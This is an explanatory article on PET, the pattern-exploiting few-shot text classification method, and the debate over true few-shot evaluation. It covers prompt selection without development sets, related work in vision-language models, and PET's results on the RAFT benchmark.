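# Schick and Schütze's "True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts" and the realistic evaluation of few-shot methods

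## How PET works, and why its results were doubted

Few-shot learning means teaching a model a task from a handful of labelled examples, here usually between 10 and 100. In few-shot text classification, the task is to sort texts into classes, such as film reviews into positive and negative. Few-shot learning is useful in practice because labels cost money and often require an expert, while unlabelled text is usually easy to get.

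In 2020 Timo Schick and Hinrich Schütze of LMU Munich introduced a few-shot method called pattern-exploiting training, or PET. With 32 examples per task, it slightly outscored GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of the time, using a model several hundred times smaller. A year later Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, argued that few-shot results were too good because researchers had chosen their prompts and training settings using many labelled examples that they did not count. Schick and Schütze (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, replied that PET does well without those extra examples. They tested it on three academic datasets and then on RAFT, a benchmark of real classification jobs. *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* published the paper in 2022.

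### From a review to a label

An ordinary classifier learns to assign label 0 or label 1 to texts such as the film review "The plot drags, but I would happily watch it again." It has to work out what the labels mean from the examples alone. Schick and Schütze (2020), who introduced PET in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, show how hard this is with three restaurant comments. The first praises a pizza, the second says there is better sushi for half the price, and the two have different labels. The third says the pizza was average and not worth the price. Nobody can tell which label it should get, because the labels might concern the quality of the food or whether the text mentions prices. One sentence describing the task is enough to resolve the ambiguity.

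PET supplies that description through a masked language model, such as BERT, RoBERTa or ALBERT, which is trained to fill in a hidden word in a text. The user writes a *pattern*, a function that turns an input into a text with one blank. Here the pattern could produce "The plot drags, but I would happily watch it again. It was ___." The user also writes a *verbalizer*, which maps each label to the word that stands for it in the blank, such as "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative.

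The model gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score for the blank. PET reads off only the scores of the label words and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

q(l | x) = exp(s(l | x)) / Σ exp(s(l′ | x))

Here s(l | x) is the score of the word for label l when the text x is inserted into the pattern, and the sum runs over all the labels l′. Suppose "great" scores 3 and "terrible" scores 1. Then exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(1) about 2.7, so the review is positive with probability 20.1 / 22.8, or 0.88, and negative with probability 0.12. The word "long" might fit the blank better than either, but the calculation leaves it out because it doesn't represent a label.

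These probabilities give a usable classifier with no training. Finetuning then adjusts the model's parameters on the labelled examples. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If the reviewer liked the film, the loss is 0.13 and the parameters change little, whereas if the correct label is negative, the loss is 2.13 and they change much more.

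### PET's three steps

The weak point of this scheme is the wording of the pattern. On Yelp restaurant reviews, where the task is to predict one to five stars, Schick and Schütze finetuned models on 10 examples with four different patterns. The worst pattern reached 39.6% accuracy and the best 52.4%. With 10 labels there is no good way of telling in advance which is which, so PET uses all of them:

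1. Finetune a separate model for each pattern on the labelled examples. This step needs the labels, and a person who understands the task well enough to write patterns and label words. Schick and Schütze train three models per pattern, because results vary from run to run.
2. Let all these models together label a large set of unlabelled texts. The original experiments used 10,000 texts per class. For each text PET averages the models' scores, giving more weight to patterns that did better on the training examples before finetuning.
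3. Train one ordinary classifier on the texts from step 2. It needs no further human input, and afterwards it does the job alone, without patterns.

The labels from step 2 are "soft", meaning they are probabilities. Suppose a second pattern gives the film review a score of 1 for positive and 2 for negative, and the weights are 0.9 for the first pattern and 0.6 for the second. The weighted averages are then 2.2 for positive and 1.4 for negative. PET halves these averages to flatten the result, then applies softmax, and the review enters the final training set as 60% positive and 40% negative. Training one model on the predictions of others in this way is called distillation. On the Yelp reviews, distillation brought PET to 52.9%, a little above the best single pattern.

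So PET needs few labels but a good deal of text. The unlabelled texts are also used in step 1, where the model is also trained on its original fill-in-the-word task to keep it from losing what it learned earlier. To test whether the extra text explains PET's success, Schick and Schütze took the ordinary classifier for Yelp and gave it further pretraining on texts from the same source. It improved but still did clearly worse than PET.

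A variant, iPET, repeats the labelling over several generations. Each time, a random quarter of the other models labels a new training set for each model, and texts they label with high confidence are more likely to be included. The sets grow fivefold each generation, so 10 examples become 50, then 250, then 1,250.

PET beat ordinary finetuning by a wide margin when there were very few labelled examples. With 10 examples from AG's News, a dataset of news stories in four classes, the ordinary classifier scored 25.0%, the same as guessing, and PET scored 87.5%. In a second paper, *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, Schick and Schütze (2020) compared PET with GPT-3 on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language-understanding tasks. They ran PET with ALBERT, using 32 labelled examples and up to 20,000 unlabelled texts per task. PET averaged 74.1 and iPET 76.8, against 73.2 for GPT-3, which had 785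 times as many parameters. They used no development set (labelled examples kept out of training and used to choose prompts, settings or stopping points) and reused the first paper's settings unchanged.

### The case against the published scores

Perez and colleagues begin by separating three things that researchers had all called few-shot learning:

- In *multi-distribution few-shot learning*, labelled data from other tasks helps to train the method or to choose its settings.
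- In *tuned few-shot learning*, the method trains on a few examples of one task, while the researcher picks the prompt and settings on a large development set from the same task.
- In *true few-shot learning*, the researcher makes every choice with the few given examples alone.

They argue that the tuned setting should not count as few-shot. Someone with 32 training examples and a development set of 300 has 332 labelled examples and could train on all of them, so the fair comparison is with ordinary supervised learning on 332 examples. This seems right, as it is hard to think of a practical situation where someone would have the 300 extra labels and not train on them.

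How could one choose a prompt without a development set? Perez and colleagues try two standard criteria, both of which reuse the training examples. Imagine five labelled film reviews and several candidate prompts. *Cross-validation* hides one review, lets the model learn from the other four, and records the loss on the hidden one. It does this for each review in turn, and the prompt with the lowest average loss wins. *Minimum description length* puts the reviews in order and predicts each label from the reviews before it, so the first from nothing and the fifth from four. With the examples divided into K parts, or folds, the two criteria are:

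CV = average over k of the loss on fold k, after training on all the other folds

MDL = average over k of the loss on fold k, after training on folds 1 to k − 1

The name "minimum description length" comes from data compression, where labels take fewer bits to store if a model predicts them better. Cross-validation measures how well a prompt works with nearly all the examples, whereas minimum description length also counts how well it works with only the first one or two.

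The main test used LAMA, a benchmark in which a language model completes facts such as the birthplace of Dante. It covers 41 relations, and Perez and colleagues had about 12 candidate prompts for each. They tested nine models, from one with 82 million parameters up to the largest GPT-3. They used in-context learning, putting five examples in the prompt and leaving the models' parameters fixed. Since the order of examples affects the result, they averaged over all 120 possible orders.

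Prompts chosen with either criterion scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt on average. They beat a randomly picked prompt, but closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, against 9% for a random pick. For most models, the chosen prompt had only about a 56% chance of beating the average prompt, and in roughly a quarter of cases accuracy fell by around 13%. More computation did not help, and neither did a more cautious version of the criterion. Raising the number of examples from 5 to 40 did not help in the models up to 6.7 billion parameters. Results on three classification tasks were similar, even with only three or four prompts to choose from.

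The second test concerned the training settings of ADAPET, a successor to PET that Derek Tam and colleagues had tuned on development data. Perez and colleagues reran ADAPET on SuperGLUE with 32 examples, using the two criteria to choose among 16 combinations of when to stop training and what share of words to mask. They repeated this on four different training sets.

| Method and how its settings were chosen | Average SuperGLUE score |
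|---|---|
| ADAPET, worst combination | 69.4 |
| ADAPET, cross-validation | 73.0 |
| ADAPET, minimum description length | 73.4 |
| ADAPET, average over all combinations | 73.9 |
| ADAPET, best combination | 77.2 |
| PET, earlier published score | 74.1 |
| iPET, earlier published score | 76.8 |

Both criteria did slightly worse than picking a combination at random. The 77.2 is best read as an upper bound, because the same validation data were used to choose the best combination and to score it. But it nearly matches the 77.3 originally reported for ADAPET, which supports the charge that tuning accounted for much of the method's apparent lead.

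### How much of this applies to PET

Perez and colleagues conclude that ADAPET scores below PET and iPET without a development set. But they did not run PET themselves. The PET and iPET scores in their table come from the earlier SuperGLUE paper. The difference between ADAPET's 73.4 and PET's 74.1 is also small compared with the 2.8-point spread in ADAPET's score across training sets, and PET's score comes from a single training set.

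The LAMA result is even less closely connected to PET. It shows that using a few examples to choose one prompt is unreliable, but PET combines several prompts, and the stated reason for doing so was the lack of a large development set. If anything, the result supports PET's approach. However, the experiments don't test whether combining prompts makes up for the missing development set.

A further objection applies directly to PET. Several papers, including both PET papers, claim to have set their training options by what Perez and colleagues call an "educated guess". Perez and colleagues doubt that anyone could have designed such elaborate methods without looking at validation scores. A researcher who tries five training schemes on a benchmark and publishes the one that worked has used the benchmark's labels, even if the final run uses none.

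The appendix of Schick and Schütze's first paper allows a partial check. Most settings come from earlier work, library defaults or the memory limit of their graphics card. They lowered the learning rate because the usual value made ordinary training unstable and brought no gain on the training set. The only setting they describe tuning on labels is the weight of the fill-in-the-word task. They split 100 labelled Yelp reviews into training and development parts, chose the best of three values, and used it for every task and training set size. Strictly counted, the Yelp result with 10 examples therefore relied on 100, and the other tasks relied on labels from Yelp, which is a mild case of the multi-distribution setting. This extra use of labels seems minor. The appendix doesn't give a comparable history for the patterns or the three-step design, so the objection still applies to them, though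 it is a suspicion, with no estimate of how many points such tuning might have added.

Perez and colleagues propose that researchers report every prompt and setting they considered, and count any example that influenced a decision, including the choice of architecture, as training data. Researchers should also run the final test once, before looking at validation scores, and should not use settings that someone tuned on the same benchmark. Future benchmarks may need to release a few labelled examples and keep the large test sets private.

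### An attempt to rescue selection

Perhaps the two criteria were poor ones. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021) pursued this idea in *FewNLU* with a simple alternative called Multi-Splits. It randomly divides the labelled examples into a training part and a development part several times, then picks the settings with the best average development score. Multi-Splits kept half of the examples for checking in the FewNLU experiments, while four-fold cross-validation leaves only a quarter.

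They compared the criteria on seven SuperGLUE tasks with 64 labelled examples, using PET on a newer model, DeBERTa. Settings chosen with Multi-Splits gave an average test score of 79.00, against 78.72 for cross-validation and 77.00 for minimum description length. The difference from cross-validation is negligible, but Multi-Splits is more clearly ahead in predicting how settings rank on the test set. Its small development sets predicted that ranking with a correlation of 0.72, against 0.44 for cross-validation and 0.37 for minimum description length. So a few dozen labels can guide the choice of settings better than Perez and colleagues' results suggest, provided one sets aside half of them for this purpose.

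Zheng and colleagues also reran PET under the same procedure as its rivals, which the earlier critique had not done. With ALBERT, PET scored 81.75 on COPA, a task about causes and effects, compared with the published 95.0. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, its score rose from 69.8 to 72.83. Two things complicate the COPA drop. First, PET had also scored 90.8 on COPA's test set in the original SuperGLUE paper, so the high figure was not confined to the development data. Second, the rerun used a simplified PET that has no unlabelled texts and treats the pattern as one more setting to choose, which removes the part of PET that was supposed to make choosing unnecessary. A rerun of iPET, which does use unlabelled texts, reached 84.00 on COPA, so the missing texts explain at most part of the drop.

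The same rerun also weakens one of Perez and colleagues' conclusions. When the methods were treated equally on ALBERT, ADAPET averaged 74.40, PET 70.74, and iPET at most 72.05. On DeBERTa, ADAPET led PET by only 0.01 points, 79.01 to 79.00.

### The same quarrel in image recognition

Perez and colleagues had also noticed the problem outside language. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, can classify pictures without any examples by comparing each one with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Its developers had tuned those phrases on ImageNet's training set of 1.28 million labelled images and reported a gain of 5% from the prompts alone.

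Many papers now adapt CLIP using a few labelled images per class, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers in this area have had much the same argument about evaluation. Many of their methods combine two sources of evidence, the class name as text and the average of the labelled images, so they need a number that sets how much weight each gets. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, report that researchers routinely tune this number on held-out labels, and in at least one influential method on the test set itself. Wang, Liu and Kong (2025), in *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, make the same complaint about earlier work in the field, and see recent papers moving towards evaluation without validation data.

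The move is far from complete. Maniamfu, Kiketa and colleagues (2026), in *LE-GDA*, describe their method as "validation-assisted". It can train on a single image per class, but on ten of its eleven datasets the cap on labelled validation images is at least 30 per class. They defend this by saying that all the methods they compare get the same allowance. That makes the ranking fair, but it doesn't show how well any of the methods would do with one training image per class and no validation images. They also point out that the published code of the method they build on chose its ImageNet setting using the same 50,000 images it used for evaluation. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, likewise use labelled validation data to select their mixture of predictors.

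In medical imaging, *Few-Shot, Now for Real* (2025) tested existing methods with no validation set and with the uneven class sizes that real diseases produce. All lost accuracy, and some occasionally did worse than the same model with no examples. *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) has since adopted those conditions, using the same fixed settings for all datasets. Selecting a model with a very small validation set can also hurt performance. In an experiment in *The Sample Complexity of Parameter-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025), ordinary selection among 577 candidates, including the original CLIP model, did worse than simply keeping the original whenever the validation set had 32 shots or fewer. A more cautious rule, which takes account of how far each candidate has moved from the original, did better than the original.

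Other proposals use a substitute for the validation set. Wang and colleagues retrieve related images from public collections and use them for validation. Choosing a candidate by its accuracy on these images alone fails, because adapting the model to the task steadily lowers that accuracy, so the unadapted model always scores best. They therefore score each candidate on both its gain on the training images and the accuracy it retains on the retrieved ones.

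Li and colleagues use only the labelled images, setting the blending number by leave-one-out cross-validation. Their accuracy is within 0.9 points of what they would get by tuning on the test labels. Their choice is much easier than the one Perez and colleagues studied, so the two results don't conflict. They have only a single number to set, and four images for each of 100 classes give them 400 checks, where the LAMA experiment had five. Li and colleagues find the method noisiest when classes and images are both few. They also find the tuning hardly worthwhile, since two simple classifiers that need no validation data beat even the perfectly tuned blend, by 1.9 and 1.5 points on average. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, combine the predictions from a range of settings instead of choosing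 one, much as PET does with its patterns.

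## The experiments without a development set

To answer the criticism, Schick and Schütze had to show that PET works without extra labels for tuning. They used datasets with plenty of labels so that they could measure accuracy, but kept those labels out of training.

Schick and Schütze used AG's News, Yelp reviews and Yahoo Questions, the last of which involves sorting questions by topic. They chose these datasets over SuperGLUE because its tasks differ from what they expected in real applications. For each dataset they drew five training sets of 10 labelled examples and five of 100, spread about evenly over the classes, and gave PET 1,000 unlabelled texts. The scores are averages over the five sets of each size.

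They wrote 23 patterns for each task, in four groups. Applied to a film review, the groups look roughly like this:

- *Null* patterns add only the blank.
- *Punctuation* patterns add the blank and a few punctuation marks.
- *Prompt* patterns add a few words, usually no more than three, such as "It was ___."
- *Question-and-answer* patterns add a full question, such as "Question: Did the reviewer like the film? Answer: ___."

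Schick and Schütze used one verbalizer per task, taken from the first PET paper, and RoBERTa-base, the smaller version of RoBERTa. Because the experiments involved hundreds of models, they trained only one per pattern and kept the training short. They also left out the extra fill-in-the-word training, which had the only setting they had earlier described tuning on labels.

Finetuning on so few examples sometimes fails outright, and without a development set the failure could go unnoticed. Schick and Schütze therefore used two checks that need no extra labels. They restarted training with a new random seed if a model got less than half of its training examples right, or if it predicted the same class for every labelled and unlabelled text. These checks detect outright failures but not mediocre performance. Schick and Schütze did not measure how much the checks helped.

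### One pattern or many

Schick and Schütze first tested whether the user has to find the best pattern. On all three datasets and with both training set sizes, question-and-answer patterns did best, followed by prompt patterns, then punctuation patterns, then null patterns. PET with all 23 patterns scored far above the average pattern and beat the best one every time. iPET improved on PET with 10 labelled examples but did worse with 100, perhaps because it had far fewer unlabelled texts than in the earlier papers.

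PET gets this result without identifying the best pattern. Choosing one would require estimating differences of a few points from 10 examples, when a single example moves the estimate by 10 points. Combining patterns helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three patterns are each right on 70% of texts and their errors are independent. All three are right on 34.3% of texts and exactly two are right on 44.1%, so a majority vote is right on 78.4%. Real patterns share a model and training examples, so their errors overlap and the gain is smaller. Someone who could use only one pattern would still have no better way to choose it.

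Recent work supports the idea that different phrasings fail on different examples. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested four language models with several phrasings of each task and found that a single phrasing was rarely best or worst on all examples. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example.

To find out how many patterns PET needs, Schick and Schütze put the 23 patterns in ten random orders and ran PET with the first one, the first two, and so on up to five. Four patterns, a manageable number to write, were enough for PET to perform nearly as well as it did with all 23.

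Schick and Schütze also tested how PET handles bad patterns. They made 20 "noise" patterns per task by putting random words around the text and assigning random words to the labels, then added these one at a time to three good patterns. Accuracy hardly changed even when more than half of the patterns were noise. PET's weighting of the patterns probably helps, since a noise pattern should do no better than guessing before finetuning and so get less weight. With noise patterns alone, PET did much worse. The user therefore needs a few good patterns but doesn't have to know which ones they are. A sensible-looking pattern that describes the wrong task may be worse than the random words they treat as the worst case, because it is more likely to push predictions consistently in one direction.

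### Other models, settings and texts

To test whether the ranking of patterns depends on the model, Schick and Schütze repeated the experiment with the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They left out BERT on Yahoo because BERT's vocabulary splits some of the label words. With few exceptions, the four groups kept their order and PET still ranked first. The rankings of individual patterns also correlated well between models, at 0.7 or higher in all cases but one.

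For the training settings, they wanted values that work across tasks, so that a user can adopt them without tuning. They varied three settings, one at a time:

- The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, ranged from 0.000001 to 0.0001. It mattered most, but 0.00001 and 0.00005 were consistently the best values, and researchers already used these for ordinary finetuning.
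- The number of training steps ranged from 10 to 1,000. Accuracy was fairly stable, with slightly better results for longer training.
- The batch size, or number of examples per step, ranged from 1 to 32. Accuracy was again fairly stable, and larger batches did slightly better.

This is reassuring for anyone who starts from the defaults. It doesn't rule out bad combinations, since only one setting moved at a time.

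In their last experiment, Schick and Schütze replaced the unlabelled texts, which some users don't have, with texts written by GPT2-XL, an older text generator from OpenAI. They showed it one or two training texts without labels and let it write another. They generated 10,000 texts when there were 10 labelled examples and 30,000 when there were 100, and discarded those that didn't end properly. In one version they also used PET's own predictions to keep the classes balanced. Accuracy with the artificial texts was within one point of accuracy with real ones, except for iPET on Yahoo with 10 labelled examples. In some cases it was higher. The comparison somewhat favours the artificial texts, since there were at least ten times as many of them before filtering. But the result is still useful to someone with no unlabelled data, who can easily generate more text.

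### Do the instructions matter?

Null patterns performed poorly, which contradicts the results of Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021). In *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, they found that null prompts are competitive with handwritten ones once a model is finetuned, so one could skip writing patterns. The two studies differ in several ways.

| | Schick and Schütze | Logan and colleagues |
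|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Three datasets, sorting texts by topic or star rating | Eight datasets from GLUE and SuperGLUE, seven of them with pairs of texts |
| Models | RoBERTa-base, then base and large versions of three models | RoBERTa-large and the largest ALBERT |
| Labelled examples | 10 or 100 in total | 32 per class, half for training and half for deciding when to stop |
| Training settings | Fixed defaults | Chosen by four-fold cross-validation |
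| Handwritten patterns | 23 per task | One from earlier work and one new one per task |

The two papers' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. Logan and colleagues also found that the handwritten patterns from earlier work did best on average. Averaging their eight scores gives 72.1 for these patterns and 69.9 for null patterns with RoBERTa, and 74.2 and 70.0 with ALBERT, so the null patterns they call "competitive" score two to four points lower.

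The handwritten patterns they used also explain part of the difference. For four of the eight datasets, the pattern from earlier work is a question mark, a blank and a comma between two sentences. This is a punctuation pattern in Schick and Schütze's terms, so half of the comparison provides little evidence about instructions in words. On SST-2, a film review dataset and the one most like Schick and Schütze's, the pattern "It was ___." beat the null pattern by 8.8 points with RoBERTa and 1.7 with ALBERT.

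Logan and colleagues also wrote new patterns by intuition, without any tuning. These did noticeably worse than the patterns from earlier work, and null patterns beat them on more datasets. Writing a good pattern may therefore be harder than Schick and Schütze imply, at least for someone who writes only one.

Even where instructions raise accuracy, the model may not understand them. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this mainly on sentence pairs from RTE. They compared proper instructions with misleading ones, such as asking whether the text is sports news, and with irrelevant remarks, such as one about overcooking fish flakes. Models learned just as fast with irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions, but did far worse with no added text. Misleading instructions gave mixed results, though each model did better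 with proper instructions than with at least one kind of misleading instruction.

The label words mattered much more. With ALBERT and 32 examples, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered the median accuracy by 22.2 points. Webson and Pavlick did not combine patterns or use unlabelled text, both of which are part of PET, so their results apply to the single models inside PET rather than the whole method.

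These results suggest another explanation for Schick and Schütze's ranking. A question-and-answer pattern differs from a null pattern both in meaning and in how much text surrounds the blank. Schick and Schütze could have separated the two effects by testing an irrelevant sentence of the same length, but they did not. Their noise patterns can't replace this test, because they also used random label words.

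However, people also cope well with irrelevant instructions. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), Webson, Loo and colleagues gave similar items to human participants, who ignored the irrelevant remarks and mostly did the RTE-style task anyway, much as the models did. When the instructions were misleading, people followed them, whereas most of the models carried on with the original task. GPT-4 behaved more like the people, though inconsistently. So success with an irrelevant prompt is weak evidence that a model doesn't understand instructions, while ignoring a clear but misleading instruction is stronger evidence.

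Schick and Schütze's practical argument doesn't depend on this. They see the need for a human to write prompts as an advantage, because instructions let a person who knows the task give the model information that 10 examples can't provide. Many researchers at the time saw it as a defect and were trying to generate prompts automatically. Schick and Schütze recommend phrasing the task as a question, using simple vocabulary and single-word labels, and writing at least a handful of patterns. Their results support this as a way to improve accuracy, but give less support to their broader hope that learning from instructions will lead towards human-like few-shot learning.

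### Prompt wording in current models

PET's models are tiny by today's standards, and most people now prompt a large model without finetuning it. How much the prompt's wording still matters depends heavily on what one measures.

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The three prompts were a bare question, a detailed method with an expert role, and an instruction to answer with one letter. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, accuracy under the three prompts was equivalent to within two percentage points. Both models got about 98% of the questions right, so a better prompt could have raised accuracy only slightly, though a bad one could still have lowered it. Ku could not establish equivalence for the two small models.

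Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, found that wording had a large effect on recent models in a different task, writing answers of an exact length. Nine models complied 54.9% of the time when told to use exactly N words, and 33.8% when told to avoid any other number of words. Negative phrasing was not the only cause, since the models complied only 36.7% of the time when given a positive sentence with the number at the end. In a wider comparison, one rewording moved Claude Opus 4.8 from first place to fifth.

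In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) looked at individual problems instead of average scores. They reworded maths and knowledge questions about 20 times each and tested eight open models. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of school maths problems as originally worded, but only 38.2% under every wording. This measure is harsh, since one wrong answer in about 20 counts as a failure, but it shows how a stable average can hide many changes on single questions.

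Some of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma-2 on science questions with 12 prompts. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across prompts when they compared the probabilities of the answer options, but half a point when another language model judged the written answers. The single-pattern models inside PET, though not its final classifier, also compare the scores of a few fixed words. This kind of scoring is more sensitive to the prompt, although finetuning should make those words more likely.

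Results on text classification are also mixed. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared ten bare prompts with ten that state the task and the possible labels. With an untuned Llama model on film reviews, instructions raised average accuracy from 69.2% to 85.4% and reduced the spread. On AG's News, however, instructions made all the untuned models worse when the researchers compared label probabilities, the opposite of what Schick and Schütze found on the same dataset with finetuned models. Adding two examples per class to the prompt removed much of the sensitivity. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) likewise reports that sensitivity drops substantially with the first example and is lower in larger models.

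A strong model's average accuracy on clear questions now depends little on the prompt, but results are still sensitive to it for small models, strict format requirements and individual examples. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models classified texts under 64 versions of a prompt, and the labels often varied most on texts that people also found ambiguous. Combining several wordings is still a sensible precaution for such cases.

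### Three objections to the design

The following objections come from an analysis of Schick and Schütze's experiments, not from a published critique.

PET's lead over the best single pattern is partly due to extra data. The final PET classifier learns from 1,000 unlabelled texts, whereas the single-pattern models see only the 10 or 100 labelled ones. Schick and Schütze's results show that this matters, because PET with one pattern scored much higher than the average single-pattern model. Combining patterns also seems to help, since PET needed about four to come close to its score with the full set. A fairer test would give each pattern its own distilled classifier and compare the best of these with PET.

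Work on images suggests that combining can be enough by itself. Luo and colleagues combined training settings in their FewTrans benchmark without any unlabelled data. On EuroSAT satellite images, with one labelled image per class, nine learning-rate settings averaged 60.0% accuracy and the best reached 71.0%. Combining the nine gave 70.2%, and a larger combination that also varied the length of training gave 70.7%. On aircraft photographs, the nine combined scored 63.4%, above the best single setting at 61.9%. Luo and colleagues used a separate labelled dataset to choose the range of settings, and they combined settings rather than patterns, so their results support PET's principle but don't measure its effect on text.

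A more awkward problem is that Schick and Schütze had developed PET on these same datasets and took the verbalizers from that work. Logan and colleagues had already pointed out that outsiders did not know how the earlier prompts were developed, and that large validation sets might have played a part. There is no evidence of this for the verbalizers, and for news topics the category names are the obvious choice. But Webson and Pavlick found that label words matter more than the rest of the prompt, and here Schick and Schütze varied them only by replacing them with random words. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how PET would perform with reasonable label words written for an unfamiliar task.

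Finally, Schick and Schütze derived their advice from labelled test results. They scored all the alternatives on thousands of labelled examples, and this is how they found that question-and-answer patterns work best, that four patterns are enough and that certain learning rates are safe. This doesn't undermine the main comparison, in which PET used all 23 patterns and settings fixed beforehand. But anyone who follows the advice on a new task benefits from labels on three other tasks, so following it is a form of multi-distribution few-shot learning. This is a reasonable way to choose defaults if they also work on tasks that weren't used to choose them. Schick and Schütze next tried them on RAFT.

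## The test on real tasks: RAFT

Alex, Lifland and colleagues (2021) built the *RAFT* benchmark to test whether language models could take over classification work normally given to research assistants. They collected 11 datasets whose labels were useful to someone. Ethan Perez, first author of the critique that prompted Schick and Schütze's paper, gave feedback on early versions of the benchmark.

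Four of the tasks come from research: finding sentences about drug side effects in medical case reports, screening papers for a review of charitable giving, identifying papers on the safety of transformative AI, and checking whether researchers' impact statements mention harmful applications. Three more involve sorting bank customers' queries by intent, detecting complaints in tweets, and detecting hate speech in tweets. The rest involve identifying unfair clauses in terms of service, identifying court statements that overrule an earlier decision, classifying news articles by reading level, and classifying institutions as universities, companies or research institutes.

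### How RAFT imitates deployment

Each task has 50 labelled examples and no development set. Alex and colleagues chose 50 because users of Elicit, a research tool, would label about that many for a job with a few thousand texts. They drew the examples at random, as a user would have to, so rare classes may have very few examples.

Entrants also get the instructions written for human labellers and, for each task, 150 to 5,000 unlabelled test texts. They may train on these texts, use labelled data from other tasks and search the web, since a real user could do the same. The leaderboard scored uploaded predictions once a week, which limited how much entrants could learn from repeated attempts.

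The score is macro F1. For each class,

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the texts correctly assigned to the class, FP those wrongly assigned to it, and FN those that belong to it but went elsewhere. Macro F1 is the average over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The overall score is the average over the 11 tasks, here multiplied by 100.

For a human baseline, Alex and colleagues had five crowd workers label each of 100 random test texts per task and used the most common answer for each text. Workers had the same instructions and 50 training examples as the entrants and could search the web, but they first had to pass a qualifying round on some of those examples. The systematic-review task used 200 texts and no qualifying round because one of its classes is very rare.

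These workers were not experts, and GPT-3 beat them on two tasks that call for specialist knowledge, overruling and AI safety papers. A law firm would give the overruling task to someone with legal training, so the human average of 73.5 is probably lower than suitably trained people would score. The samples are also small. With 100 texts and 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, so a human score on a single task could easily be several points too high or too low.

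### What Schick and Schütze submitted

The entry used the defaults from the controlled experiments. Schick and Schütze used only question-and-answer patterns and wrote four pattern-verbalizer pairs per task, each combining one pattern with one set of label words. They changed RAFT's instructions as little as possible. For example, the instruction for the drug task became "Is this sentence related to an adverse drug effect (ADE)?" For tasks with two classes, one pattern included the full task description and the other left it out. Each pattern was paired once with "yes" and "no" as label words and once with "true" and "false".

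Schick and Schütze replaced RoBERTa-base with ALBERT-xxlarge, a slower model that had done better in earlier few-shot work. They trained three models for each of the four pairs, so 12 models labelled the texts for each task.

The banking task needed a different approach. It has 77 classes, such as changing a PIN, and many of them can't be expressed in a single word that would fill a blank. With only 50 labelled queries, at least 27 classes have no example at all. Schick and Schütze handled this in four steps:

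1. They turned the task into a yes/no question: is this the correct intent for this query? Each labelled query gave one true pair, with its correct intent, and four false pairs, with random wrong intents. The 50 queries became 250 pairs.
2. They used iPET to train a second generation of models. For each of the 77 intents, the first generation picked the two unlabelled queries that seemed most likely to belong to it. Every intent now had examples, though some of them were presumably wrong.
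3. The models checked every unlabelled query against all 77 intents. For 5,000 queries, that is 385,000 checks per model.
4. They trained an ordinary classifier with 77 outputs, which needs only one pass per query. Its target probability for each intent was proportional to the probability that the intent was correct.

As an example of the last step, suppose there are only three intents and, for some query, the models give them probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 of being correct. These add up to 1.2, so dividing each by 1.2 gives targets of 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08.

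The two checks for failed training were useful here. The final banking classifier did not fit its training data until Schick and Schütze raised the number of training steps from 2,000 to 5,000. On the terms-of-service task, some models gave every text the same label, and doubling the number of steps fixed this.

### The scores

At the time, PET had the best average score of any automatic method on RAFT. The runner-up, SetFit, uses no patterns. It finetunes a sentence embedding model so that texts with the same label have similar embeddings, then trains a simple classifier on those embeddings.

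| Task | GPT-3 | SetFit | PET | Crowd workers | PET minus workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug side effects | 68.6 | 72.6 | 82.2 | 83.0 | −0.8 |
| Banking queries | 29.9 | 53.8 | 59.3 | 60.7 | −1.4 |
| Impact statements | 67.9 | 87.2 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 0.0 |
| Reading level | 43.1 | 52.1 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 0.0 |
| Overruling | 93.7 | 90.7 | 90.8 | 91.7 | −0.9 |
| Systematic review | 51.6 | 49.3 | 49.3 | 46.8 | +2.5 |
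| AI safety papers | 65.6 | 62.8 | 63.8 | 60.9 | +2.9 |
| Terms of service | 57.4 | 62.0 | 57.6 | 62.7 | −5.1 |
| Twitter complaints | 82.1 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 89.7 | −7.3 |
| Institution type | 76.9 | 68.2 | 81.6 | 90.8 | −9.2 |
| Hate speech | 52.6 | 53.2 | 48.3 | 72.2 | −23.9 |
| **Average** | **62.7** | **66.9** | **69.6** | **73.5** | **−3.9** |

Schick and Schütze describe PET as near-human on seven of the 11 tasks, which by these scores are the first seven in the table.

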